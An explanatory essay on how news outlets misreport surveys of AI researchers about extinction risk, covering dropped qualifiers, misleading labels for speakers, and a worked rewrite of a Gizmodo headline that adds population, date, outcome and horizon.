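The slogan on the other side comes from the University College London survey, in which 3.4% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. Responsible AI UK's article correctly reports that 3% of researchers were "most worried" about the scenario, but one of its headings reads "What worries AI researchers? Not human extinction". By April 2026, Intelligibberish had dropped the word "most" in *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

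The same survey shows how much that word matters. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 77% of respondents chose misinformation and 65% chose the use of personal data without consent on a question that evidently allowed several answers. Only 8.8% named misinformation as their single greatest worry and 4.0% named privacy, so many more researchers worry about each issue than rank it first. The gap might be smaller for existential risk, but the 3.4% doesn't measure how many researchers worry about it.

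Both sides could quote real survey figures. Someone who wants researchers to sound alarmed can count those who give at least a 10% chance to a broadly defined disaster with no deadline, while someone who wants them to sound calm can ask for their single greatest worry. Each side could also have found support in the other's survey. In ESPAI's 2022 round, 25% of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at zero. In the London survey, four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, and only 29% were in favour.

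Survey teams make similar choices before journalists see the results. Some researchers told Scientific American that ESPAI's questions might reflect the concerns of its funders, several of whom have backed campaigns on existential risk. The London team also had a message, since Responsible AI UK's article calls the results a "clear corrective to the media hype".

### Experts, pioneers or people in the industry

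When company staff warned of extinction in September 2026, outlets described much the same group in very different ways. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) describes them one way in the headline and another in the summary.

| Description | Source | What readers might infer |
|---|---|---|
| "AI experts" | Zeteo | They are qualified to judge the chance of extinction |
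| "Top AI pioneers" | Chivers | Their past achievements make the warning more reliable |
| "Its own builders" | Axios | They know the technology from the inside |
| "Some researchers" | Brown, headline | Other researchers disagree |
| "People in the artificial intelligence industry" | Brown, summary | They have inside knowledge and money at stake |

"Some researchers" is the only description that suggests disagreement, but it omits that many of the speakers work for AI companies. "People in the artificial intelligence industry" discloses that interest, but it also covers sales staff. "Pioneers" suits Hinton, but helping to invent modern machine learning isn't evidence that someone can predict how governments would respond to a crisis. "Builders" fits Coxon, who trained models, better than Hubinger, who works on making them safe.

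"AI experts" is the least informative label of all. Zeteo wrote in its headline that nine of them were warning that AI could "kill us all very soon", though one of the nine, Wolfe, had said he didn't know how likely literal extinction was. To its credit, Zeteo gave people's employers and jobs in the article itself. The five words "Alignment science lead at Anthropic" show what Hubinger knows about and who pays him.

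Labels can also favour one group over another. Barakat found that the people called "AI experts" in the New York Times articles usually worked in the technology industry, while a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, was called an "outside expert". The distinction makes some sense in a story about an unreleased model, which few professors have used, but it isn't obvious who the outsiders are on the question of extinction.

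### Rewriting a sentence

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* omits details of the 2023 survey it reports. Its first sentence gives 5% as the chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". In the survey, the median estimate was 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for losing control of AI, and both questions covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

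An even looser version would be "Experts say there is a 5% chance AI will kill us all." The table adds the missing details one at a time.

| Detail added | Change to the text | Total words |
|---|---|---|
| None | Experts say there is a 5% chance AI will kill us all. | 12 |
| Population | Machine learning researchers say there is a 5% chance AI will kill us all. | 14 |
| Number asked and answering | Machine learning researchers put the chance that AI will kill us all at 5%, the median of 1,321 answers. The survey went to 18,459 people, and 2,778 replied. | 28 |
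| Date | Begin with "In October 2023". | 31 |
| Outcome | Replace "kill us all" with "cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". | 37 |
| Horizon | Replace "will cause" with "will one day cause". | 39 |
| Another group's figure | Add "In 2022, forecasters with unusually accurate records put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%." | 57 |

Naming the population takes two words and is the most useful addition for its length, because "experts" could mean a group whose median estimate of extinction risk is below 1% or one whose median is 25%.

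The numbers add only 14 words. With them, readers can see that 5% is the middle of a range of answers and that most of the people invited didn't reply. But a writer who mentioned only the 1,321 and the 18,459 would imply a response rate of 7% instead of 15%, because fewer than half of the respondents received this version of the question.

Giving the date takes three words and shows readers that the answers are about three years old. Stating the outcome takes six and corrects the most serious error, since some respondents may have been thinking of a future in which everybody survives. Adding "one day" takes two and stops readers from assuming that the 5% applies to the next few years.

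The other group's figure is the longest addition, at 18 words. It shows readers that the answer depends on who is asked, but it also gives the writer another chance to be selective. The superforecasters' 0.38% makes 5% look high, while the 25% from the Summit on Existential Security would make it look low. Including both would be fairer and take about 20 more words.

The full version is nearly five times as long as the original:

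Machine learning researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI will one day cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The survey went to 18,459 people, of whom 2,778 replied and 1,321 answered this question. In 2022, forecasters with unusually accurate track records put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%.

That would fit in an article but not in a headline. An editor with room for only 12 words, the length of the original, could still name the population and avoid promising that everybody dies:

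> Survey: AI researchers see 5% risk AI causes extinction or similar disaster
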